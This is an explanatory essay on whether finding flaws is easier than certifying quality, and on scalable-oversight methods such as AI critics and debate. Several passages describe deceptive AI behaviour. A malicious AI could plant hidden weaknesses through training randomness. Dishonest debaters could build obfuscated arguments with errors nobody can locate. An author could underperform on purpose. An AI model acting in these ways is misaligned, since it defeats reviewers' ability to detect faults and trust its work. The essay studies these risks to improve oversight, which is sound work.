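# Finding flaws versus verifying quality in the evaluation of AI and human work

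## What it means to look for flaws, and what it means to certify quality

Evaluating a piece of work can mean looking for flaws in it, or it can mean establishing that the work is good, or at least good enough to use. Editors, code reviewers and auditors mostly look for flaws, and when they find none, they treat the work as good enough. Whether that step is sound has become a practical question in artificial intelligence, because AI models now write code, proofs and analyses that their reviewers could not have produced themselves. Several methods for supervising such models ask a person or another model mainly to point out mistakes and confirm them, which works only if mistakes are easier to establish than quality.

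### The terms, in one example

Suppose someone asks for a short program that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order and keeps every number. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the program returns 1, 2, 3, which is in the right order but is missing a 3. This is a *flaw*, a specific way in which a piece of work fails a requirement. A *critic* is a person or model whose task is to find flaws, and a *critique* is a critic's claim that a particular flaw exists, with reasons ("this program loses repeated numbers, because it stores each value only once"). The list 3, 1, 3, 2 and its output form a *witness*, which is evidence for a flaw that someone can check without judging the whole work. A person who cannot read code could still run the program and count the numbers. Failing tests and contradictions between two pages of a report are also witnesses.

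A flaw exists only relative to a requirement. *sort(+List1, -List2)*, a page in the manual for the constraint programming system ECLiPSe, describes a sorting command that deliberately removes duplicates and points to a separate command that keeps them. A user who sorts a list containing duplicates with the first command and gets 1, 2, 3 has the result the manual describes.

A *full specification* states everything the work must satisfy, precisely enough to settle every case. For sorting, the usual one has two conditions: the output is in order, and it is a permutation of the input, with the same items the same number of times. A *partial specification* gives some conditions that any acceptable work must meet, but meeting them does not guarantee that the work is acceptable. "The output is in ascending order" is a weak partial specification of sorting. A program can satisfy it by ignoring its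 input and filling the n places of the list with the numbers 1 to n. The University of Washington's teaching slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives this example. Adding the permutation condition rules that program out, but some users also need a stable sort, which leaves items with equal keys in their original order. For example, customers listed alphabetically should stay alphabetical within each city when sorted by city. Textbook definitions leave other questions open too. In *What is a sorting function?*, Fritz Henglein asks whether they cover only numbers or also strings, sets and trees. Since even sorting takes this much care to specify, we are unlikely to get a full specification of a good medical opinion or research plan.

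A *clean review* is one that ends with no upheld flaw, even if the critic raised complaints that did not survive checking. A reviewer's *missed-flaw rate* is the share of flawed works they pass, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound works they reject. A reviewer who passes 10 of 40 flawed sorting programs and rejects 3 of 60 sound ones has a missed-flaw rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a missed-flaw rate of zero.

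### One instance against every instance

Write f(x) for the program's output on input x, and R(x, f(x)) for "this output meets the requirement for this input". The two verdicts a reviewer might reach then look like this:

- There is a flaw: ∃x ¬R(x, f(x)), or "for at least one input, the output fails".
- There is no flaw: ∀x R(x, f(x)), or "for every input, the output is right".

Each statement is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true. A single list that the program sorts incorrectly proves the first, but passing tests can't prove the second while any inputs remain untried. Random testing would probably miss the lost duplicates. If a tester draws lists of five whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 at random, about 99% contain no repeats, and the program sorts those correctly. Twenty such tests would all pass about 82% of the time.

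The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases, so observations of particular cases can never prove it. But if the law implies that something cannot happen, and it happens, it follows that the law is false. Popper therefore required only that experience could refute a scientific theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* explains that, on this view, a theory that withstands rigorous tests is corroborated but never verified, and scientists may keep it provisionally as the best available. Work that passes a review without any flaws being found is in much the same position, and how much that result counts depends on how hard the reviewer tried to find flaws.

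Popper also admitted that people can always dodge a refutation by adding an auxiliary assumption or changing a definition after the fact. A programmer who answers the critique by claiming that "sort" had always meant "sort and remove duplicates" is changing a definition, whereas the ECLiPSe manual states that behaviour in advance. Popper proposed a rule of method that forbids such escapes, and in later work he wanted scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in practice he never took a single conflicting observation as enough, because the observation may itself be mistaken. Critics can likewise raise false alarms by misreading a program or mistyping a test.

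In computing, the standard statement of the asymmetry comes from Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which considers a machine that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence". Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ. With 100 components, each 99% likely to be correct, that comes to 37%.

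Dijkstra's conclusion that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence applies to mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box, seeing only inputs and outputs. People often quote it without this condition. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra argued that someone who studies the internal structure can reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. For example, a sorting program that only swaps pairs of items cannot lose a duplicate, whatever the list, and a reader of the code can see this without running a test. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds another exception, which is that testing every possible input does prove correctness when the inputs are finite and few.

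Certifying quality is sometimes possible, but it requires a specification worth certifying against and either a complete search or an argument that covers every case. For a sorting program, a specification that only requires output in ascending order is too weak, because a flawless proof could then certify a program that ignores its input and writes 1 to n.

### Three claims that are often run together

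Writers who say that finding flaws is easier than verifying quality may have any of these in mind:

- **(a)** Checking a flaw once someone has pointed it out is easier than finding it.
- **(b)** Showing that bad work is bad is easier than showing that good work is good.
- **(c)** A critic can work without a full specification.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives the clearest case for (a). In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs that human readers would be unlikely to find. If a second model names a line and an input on which that line misbehaves, a person can check it. The same applies to the sorting program, where a tester has to think of trying a repeated number, but once somebody suggests it, the check takes seconds. The advantage shrinks when the witness is complicated. Leike agreed with a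 questioner that proving a bug may take an elaborate test case, which then needs reviewing too, perhaps with another assistant's help. Some flaws also have no convenient witness. For example, watching a program run for an hour on a certain input does not show that it will run forever.

Experiments that measure whether an AI's critiques improve people's judgements are most directly relevant to (a). They reveal much less about flaws that no critic raises. Leike also concedes that the assistant may have missed some bugs even when a person can confirm each one it reports.

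Claim (b) compares two verdicts, and it does not hold for every kind of work. It clearly holds for the sorting program, because one wrongly sorted list shows that the program is faulty, while showing that it is correct takes a general argument. It barely holds for a completed sudoku. A row with two 7s shows that the grid is wrong, but checking all 27 rows, columns and boxes is enough to show that a grid is right, and that takes a minute or two. Claim (a) still holds for the sudoku, because checking a row someone has pointed to is quicker than scanning the grid for the error. To test (b), researchers need to give reviewers both flawed and sound work, and measure how often they miss flaws and how often they reject sound work. A study that plants errors and counts how many the reviewers catch measures only the first rate.

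On (c), a critic might know that a sorted list should be as long as the original but not that it should be a permutation of it. This critic can still prove the duplicate-dropping program wrong, since four numbers went in and three came out, but would pass the program that writes 1 to n, because its output has the right length and order. A partial specification can therefore be enough to prove that work is wrong, but a clean review based on it covers only the conditions the critic had in mind. The evidence on (c) is partly conceptual, about what a critic must already know to call something a flaw, and partly historical, since people have long reviewed work that nobody could fully specify, and some of that work later failed in use.

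### Why AI developers lean on the asymmetry

Developers train many models with human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This method assumes that the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Leike points out that as AI improves, models take on harder tasks, but people's unaided ability to evaluate the work stays the same. Once tasks are too hard for people to evaluate reliably, training rewards whatever looks right to the raters. Leike proposes using AI to help people evaluate AI, an approach known as scalable oversight.

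The written case for expecting this to work is an essay by Leike (2022), *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, where "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Its central principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. This is a different comparison from (a), (b) and (c): it sets the effort of judging a piece of work against the effort of producing it. Leike supports it from several directions:

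- Computer scientists know a large class of problems, called NP, in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most of them believe that solving some of these problems is far harder.
- Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in.
- Shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build.
- Companies judge employees with a small fraction of the effort that the employees' work takes.

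Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and Leike estimates that reviewing one takes around 12. When separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, so the reviews provide real information for little effort, but less than the 77% figure suggests. Two committees can also agree and be wrong if both overlook the same flaw. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

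Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is a genuine signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work by an author who wants to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick existed would miss it. If code is too risky to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is hidden in it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more ordinary cases. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in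 general would take years.

Work can have no visible flaw and still lack convincing support. Leike gives the example of code that relies on a model's unexplained "intuition" that some number is prime, and says reviewers would have to throw the code out whether or not the intuition is correct. This policy accepts a higher false-alarm rate in exchange for a lower missed-flaw rate. Leike acknowledges that developers would lose work the model had done well, but thinks this loss may be bearable in alignment research.

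By 2025 researchers were stating the idea more cautiously. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert-checked solutions with their errors marked, describes it as the key hypothesis behind debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who is usually weaker than they are. The hypothesis is that in many domains, spotting what is wrong with a false statement may take less work than directly confirming a true one. This is close to (b), but it allows for tasks where finding flaws is not easier.

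Recchia and colleagues also ask that judges find the actual error. They note that most earlier studies checked whether judges rejected bad solutions, but few checked whether the judges had identified what was wrong. A judge who rejects the sorting program, wrongly believing that it mishandles negative numbers, has reached the right verdict by luck. The same judge would reject a sound program for the same reason and accept another program that drops duplicates.

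## Arguments about whether a flaw can be shown without a full specification

Claim (c), that a critic can work without a full specification, has a short proof. Let S(w) mean "work w meets its full specification" and P(w) mean "w meets some condition that all acceptable work must meet". Then S(w) implies P(w), so any work that fails P also fails S, and a critic can conclude this without knowing anything else about S. Work that passes P may still fail S. The proof holds only if P is actually required, and it only helps with flaws that break a condition the critic can state.

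Such conditions can be very weak. If page 4 of a report gives March sales of 300 and page 9 gives 340, at least one page is wrong, and a critic can show this without knowing the true figure. Invariants, which are conditions that should hold throughout a process, work similarly. A transfer between two accounts should leave their combined balance unchanged, so a program that changes the total is faulty, whatever else the bank requires of it. The requirement not to crash is even weaker and applies to nearly every program. Checking conditions like these often shows that something is wrong without showing what, so someone still has to find out, for example, which page of the report to correct.

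### Testing programs when nobody knows the right answer

Software testers have relied on partial specifications for decades, often because they have nothing better. A *test oracle* is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the *oracle problem*. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described a class of "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already know, so nobody has the correct answer to compare the output with. A simulation of how a galaxy formed is one example.

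Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that it misses no flaws, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that it raises no false alarms. An oracle built from genuine requirements is complete, because correct output always meets them, but it is usually not sound. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on using language models to judge program outputs, gives the example of checking that any year a program reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes this check but wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year.

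Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced a way of getting conditions out of programs whose individual outputs are hard to check. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate as they should. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate it with the sine function. Most people can't say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), but for every x,

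sin(x) = sin(π − x).

Suppose a tester runs a sine program on 12 and on π − 12, which is about −8.858. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), a correct program would return the same number for both, apart from rounding. If the programmer has mistakenly treated the inputs as degrees instead of radians, the program returns 0.2079 and −0.1540. The tester can conclude from the mismatch that the program has a bug without knowing the correct output for either input, and anyone who accepts the identity can confirm this by rerunning the program on both.

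If the two outputs agree, that shows much less, because a program that returns 0 for every input also passes, as does one that returns the sine with its sign flipped. Adding a second identity, sin(−x) = −sin(x), does not catch either program, but adding the known value sin(π/2) = 1 catches both. A program that returns the cube of the sine still satisfies all three conditions, though it is wrong for almost every input. Each condition rules out some faulty programs, but no short list of such conditions rules out all of them.

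A tester can still use a passing test to choose what to test next. Chen, Cheung and Yiu describe a search program with a bug that makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. In their method, the tester then searches for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, and the program fails to find either. They suggest a similar approach for a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map, because checking the answer directly is impractical for large maps. The tester can swap the start and the destination and check that the distance stays the same, as it should.

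Chen, Cheung and Yiu point out that this last condition fails on a map with one-way streets, so a tester who applied it there would reject correct programs. The proof of (c) assumes that the critic's conditions are real requirements, but people can't always tell whether they are. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that infers possible invariants from a program's runs, in which people who reviewed the invariants misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

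Language models often make this kind of error when they write test suites. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests from the descriptions of 164 small programming tasks, then ran the tests on solutions already known to be right or wrong. Suites by four models from the open Qwen2.5 family missed only 2 to 6% of the wrong solutions, but their false-alarm rates were 58 to 81%. Most of the faulty suites expected wrong outputs, and some required behaviour that the description never mentioned. Discarding every suite that rejected one known-correct solution cut the false-alarm rate to about 5% or less, but it removed 61 to 80% of the suites. So one way to check a critic's conditions is to apply them to work already known to be good.

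### Omissions

A wrong entry in a list is there for a critic to question, while a missing entry is not. Chen and colleagues turned this into an argument about answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. Suppose the reviewer has a perfect adviser who will say whether any word the reviewer names belongs in the key. The reviewer can't ask about every word in the language and does not know how many belong. If the question asks for words meaning "large" and the key reads "big, huge, tiny", one question about "tiny" exposes the error. Now compare two possibilities:

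- The acceptable words are exactly "big" and "huge".
- The acceptable words are "big", "huge" and "vast".

The adviser's answers about the three words in the key are the same in both cases. The reviewer can tell the cases apart only by asking about "vast", which requires thinking of the missing word first. Checking the existing entries therefore can't establish that the key is complete, though a reviewer may still notice an omission. The argument applies to people as much as to models.

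Chen and colleagues measured the difference using 240 synonym questions from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Models reviewed a clean version of each answer key, a version with two wrong words added, and a version with two correct words removed, and could propose removals and additions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found 71% of the planted wrong words and 10% of the planted omissions, while the 14-billion model found 86% and 15%. The paper's headline claim that models find wrong entries six to seven times as often as omissions is based on these results. The ratio fell to 2.3 for the 72-billion model, which found 38% of the omissions but also proposed about 5.5 unneeded additions per clean key, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models.

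Raw detection rates overstate the ability of a reviewer who edits everything. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a further test with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and subtracted the rate at which it made the same kind of edit to a clean key from its detection rate. They also added an easier task, in which the reviewer saw a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", so any omitted word was visible in the list.

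| Keys reviewed by GPT-5.1 | Planted flaw | Found | Same kind of edit on clean keys | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule applied to a printed list | Wrong entry | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Rule applied to a printed list | Omission | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |
| Synonyms | Wrong entry | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Synonyms | Omission | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |

For omissions from the printed lists, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to +19.7 points, so the data do not establish that GPT-5.1 identified missing words more often than it added words to clean keys. I would put less weight on the −27.3 for synonyms. The subtraction is harsh because adding any word to a clean key is easier than naming the particular word that someone removed. WordNet also lacks some genuine synonyms, so a few of the "unneeded" additions were probably right.

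Whether an omission has a witness depends on what the critic can compare the work with. When the sorting program turned 3, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, anyone could point to the missing 3, because the input lists everything the output should contain. A reviewer who knows that a key should have ten entries can tell that a key with nine is incomplete, but still has to find the tenth. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write the double-letter rule and similar ones as short programs instead of listing the words, the results were almost perfect. Omissions are hardest to find when no such list, count or rule exists, as with synonyms or the risks that a safety report ought to discuss.

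A review process that mostly strikes things out will therefore tend to leave omissions behind. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a school-assessment system with 43,227 scored items, where models reviewed drafts of the answer keys over several rounds. Wrong entries became less common with each round, and omissions more common. The answer-key errors that an automated grader diagnosed in failed items included 316 omissions and 33 wrong entries. Nobody independently checked the grader's diagnoses, so these counts are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

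### Faults of the whole, and disputes about the standard

Some work is poor even though every part of it is correct, because it answers the wrong question. Suppose a hospital asks whether a drug prevents deaths and receives a careful report showing that the drug lowers blood pressure. A critic who has only the report might find nothing wrong with it, but a critic who also has the request can confirm the mismatch as easily as they could confirm a contradiction. When there is no record of the question, whether the work answers the wrong one is often a matter of argument.

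Poor design and mediocrity are harder to demonstrate because they involve a comparison with something better. A program that sorts a million items by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while good methods need about 20 million. The slow program's output is always correct, so it passes every test that has no time limit. The most convincing critique is a faster program, which the critic has to write or know about. Similarly, the best evidence that a research plan is dull is a more interesting plan. An author who deliberately does less than their best also leaves no faulty line to point to. In these cases, finding the flaw takes some of the same ability as doing the work well, so being the critic saves much less effort than expected.

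In matters of taste, critics may disagree about the requirement itself. One editor objects when an essay uses the first person, and another objects when it doesn't. A judge can confirm that the word "I" appears, but this doesn't show that using it is a flaw. A publisher can adopt a house style in advance, much as Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. Departures from the style can then be shown to be flaws, but only relative to that style. Without such an agreement, a review that finds no flaws in a poem or a logo mainly reflects one reviewer's preferences.

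I know of no experiment that isolates this problem. The nearest evidence in these studies comes from the school-assessment system, where the grader re-examined items it had already graded. It repeated 96 to 99% of its passes, but only 25% of its fails on questions with open-ended answers. A single fail from this grader was therefore weak evidence of a flaw. The 25% does not directly measure disagreement about standards, because the grader passed most items, and even a little random error would then produce many fails that it does not repeat.

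### Wentworth's objection and the replies to it

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. Wentworth's main example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print one word and end, but verifying that a given program halts can be extremely hard. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. For example, a program could search through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and stop if it finds a contradiction. To know whether it halts, a reviewer would have to know whether the axioms are consistent.

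The example is also a problem for claim (b). If a program with no input halts, a long enough run proves it, so the good work has a witness, but no run of any length can show that a program never halts. This reverses the usual asymmetry, because the requirement here is that something eventually happens and the flaw is that it never does.

One commenter replied that the reviewer is free to reject whatever is hard to check, and compared the task to building a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, and perhaps a discussion of what "tall" means, but the reviewer can ask for a taller one. Someone who wanted a halting program and received the search through arithmetic can likewise say "try again". Another commenter proposed a more exact policy, in which authors supply a proof with the program and the reviewer sends back any proof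 that is too hard to follow. This shifts work from the reviewer to the author, who is often better able to do it. For example, if an author multiplies two 300-digit primes, a reviewer who sees only the product generally has to factor it to check that it has exactly two prime factors, but the author can supply the primes.

Wentworth answered that borderline cases were not the main difficulty. A verifier has to be right about every input it might receive, and an adversary can look for work that fools both the verifier and the person relying on it. The reviewer would have no reason to send such work back, because it would not look hard to check. Wentworth also suspected that everyday experience misleads us, since people mostly delegate tasks whose results are easy to verify. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If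 missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The first commenter replied that under the same penalty for errors, nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not certainty.

The discussion then turned to software security, where the two sides were partly defending different claims. Wentworth held that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The commenter accepted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder, but defended claim (a), thinking it more relevant that people can easily confirm a *correct report* of a vulnerability and that AI critics could supply the reports. A third participant objected that repeatedly reporting and fixing problems never gives anyone good reason to believe that the code does exactly what its users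 want. This objection seems right to me, and it holds even if (a) is true.

They also disagreed about how often (a) fails. The commenter asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone reported it. Wentworth replied that we would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare, and suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code. The commenter had looked at some entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The commenter also proposed looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. A critic can prove that software is vulnerable by breaking into it, even if a reviewer can't follow the argument, but a critic of a long-term policy plan has no equivalent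 way to prove the point.

Sending back whatever is hard to check also means rejecting some sound work, which the reply about the sand pile leaves out. Suppose 80 of 100 submitted programs are sound, and reviewers can confirm 50 of those. If they reject everything else, they may never pass a flawed program, but they turn away 30 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 37.5%. Some authors can do extra work and resubmit in a simpler form. Many websites have accepted a similar loss. Because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML, they refuse raw HTML from users and offer a restricted formatting language instead. The users lose some harmless designs but probably don't miss them much. The loss could be more serious in research, where the work that is hardest to check may include the most original, and no simpler version may exist.

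### Formal proof

Proof assistants reject all unproved work. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects an incomplete proof even if the theorem is true. Acceptance certifies that the formal statement holds in every case it covers, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses what people meant.

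Formal translations of mathematical statements are often unfaithful to the original. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% were faithful. A mistake in translation can make a theorem easier to prove. For example, if a theorem assumes that n is both less than 3 and greater than 5, no such n exists, so any conclusion follows.

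Che and colleagues built a tool that checks a formal statement for signs of unfaithfulness without using the informal one. It searches for counterexamples, tests whether the assumptions contradict each other, and tries dropping each assumption to see whether the theorem needs it. For instance, a theorem stating that n − m + m = n for natural numbers in Lean has to assume that m is at most n, because subtraction stops at zero and so 0 − 1 + 1 comes to 1. The tool uses only a partial specification, made up of conditions that every sensible theorem should satisfy, and has no information about what the particular theorem was for.

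Che and colleagues ran the tool on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness. When they counted only counterexamples and contradictory assumptions as flags, it flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly, for a precision of 0.96. Even those two flags may be correct, because both statements are false when n is 0, although they are labeled faithful. When they also counted unnecessary assumptions, the tool flagged 85 statements with a precision of 0.88, so a flag was strong evidence of a fault. Its recall, the share of unfaithful statements it flagged, was 5% on the strict count and 8% on the broad one, which gives a missed-flaw rate of 92 to 95%. By my calculation from these figures, about 60% of all the statements were unfaithful, as were about 59% of those left unflagged, so the absence of a flag was almost no evidence that a statement was faithful.

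The unfaithful statements the tool missed were true and consistent, but they were about the wrong thing. Some had a quantifier in the wrong place, and others covered a different range of numbers than the author intended. Like the hospital's report on blood pressure, they look wrong only when compared with the original request. Che and colleagues also gave both versions of each statement to a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, and asked whether they matched. The model found 87% of the unfaithful statements, far more than the tool, but its flags were less reliable on difficult material. Of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged, only 40 were unfaithful. On its broad count, the tool flagged eight statements from the same set, seven of them correctly.

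A correct judgement that a statement is faithful can go out of date, because the definitions the statement depends on may later change. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 approvals of theorems in Lean's mathematics library and followed them through 229 real revisions. In 118 cases, the formal meaning of the theorem, or of a definition it relied on, changed enough that a reviewer needed to look again. In 78 of those cases, the text of the statement had not changed.

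## What has been proved about debate

Critiques and the replies to them can be mistaken or dishonest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems continue the exchange until they reach a point simple enough for a person to judge. Both systems answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train the systems by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did.

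"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising someone on where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about expedited service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

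The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test in each setting. This hypothesis is stronger than claim (a), that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, because the honest debater also has to find the flaw.

### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the total of 1,024 payments, and the judge has no time to add them up. The true total is $51,200, but Alice claims $51,300. The rules require Alice to give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the subtotals don't add up to $51,300, the judge sees the contradiction. If they do, at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives subtotals again. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 payments to 512, then 256, and after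 ten rounds to a single payment. Alice has claimed that this payment was $150. The judge looks it up and finds that it was $50, after doing ten additions and checking one entry.

If Alice's total is correct, she can give true subtotals in every round, and the final entry will match whichever halves Bob names. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a million payments would take about 20 rounds.

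This works only if Bob can tell which subtotal is false. Here that means adding up 512 numbers, which is trivial for a computer. The judge also needs to see the actual payment. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

Their own version of the example counts the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. The judge again does simple arithmetic and finally checks whether one number is prime. Bob's job is far harder, because he must know how many primes lie in each half of an enormous range. The best method they cite for counting primes takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is too many to carry out when n is a few hundred.

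### What perfect debaters could settle

Computer scientists say that an algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. With one adviser who proposes solutions, the judge can also confirm answers to NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle questions of the form

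∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "for question q, can Alice make a statement x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all".

Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of moves, and what state a deterministic simulation reaches after exponentially many steps. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for all" statements. The debaters take turns filling in the values.

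The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. It does not show that training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect machine learning to handle all of PSPACE. They also want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. In their only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels the debaters chose.

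### Errors that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and human judges, mainly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, such as saying something ambiguous and later picking whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers changed the rules to stop them. For AI debaters, the remedy for ambiguity is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was disputed later, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly.

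They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain an error that no participant can efficiently locate. Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build one:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
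4. Repeat many times.

If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will probably be false, but the debater who made them may not know which. The honest opponent knows that the answer is wrong and so there must be an error somewhere, but can't say where.

A simplified example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly prove that it has prime factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could always tell which one could keep halving the range, as Bob did to find the false payment, and factor RSA-2048 after about a thousand repetitions. Nobody can do that, so the honest debater cannot always tell which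 claim to challenge.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about the physics questions they were studying, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them and saw no way to distinguish these from honest arguments. Honest arguments can also have many steps. Two honest examples already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. A judge who checks some of the steps will find them all correct if the argument is honest, and almost always if it is obfuscated. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten steps at random finds it 1% of the time.

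If a judge penalized debaters for alleging an error without locating it, honest critics of obfuscated arguments would be punished, but if the judge believed them, dishonest debaters could defeat any long, correct argument by alleging an error in it. Claim (a) still holds for obfuscated arguments, since people could easily confirm the false step if somebody pointed to it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They thought many important decisions had no such argument behind them. Experts can be justifiably confident from experience they can't break down into steps a layperson could follow. Later work on debate has mostly tried to handle one of these two kinds of argument.

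### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring a complete argument from the start. They treat human judgment as a black box, which the participants can ask questions but can't inspect. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of this work, gives the example of an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Its instructions include leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding what counts as one takes human judgment. The basic protocol has three steps:

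1. Alice writes out every step of the work, including a prediction of what a person would answer to each question of judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that is allegedly wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice has made a mistake, Bob can find it by going through the steps in order. The honest side needs only slightly more computing time than the work itself takes, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgments is constant, so reviewing 10,000 studies takes no more judgments than reviewing ten. People don't always agree, so in another version Alice predicts the probability of each answer. If Bob disputes a prediction, the judge asks several people for answers and compares the prediction with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check their main theorem for this version.

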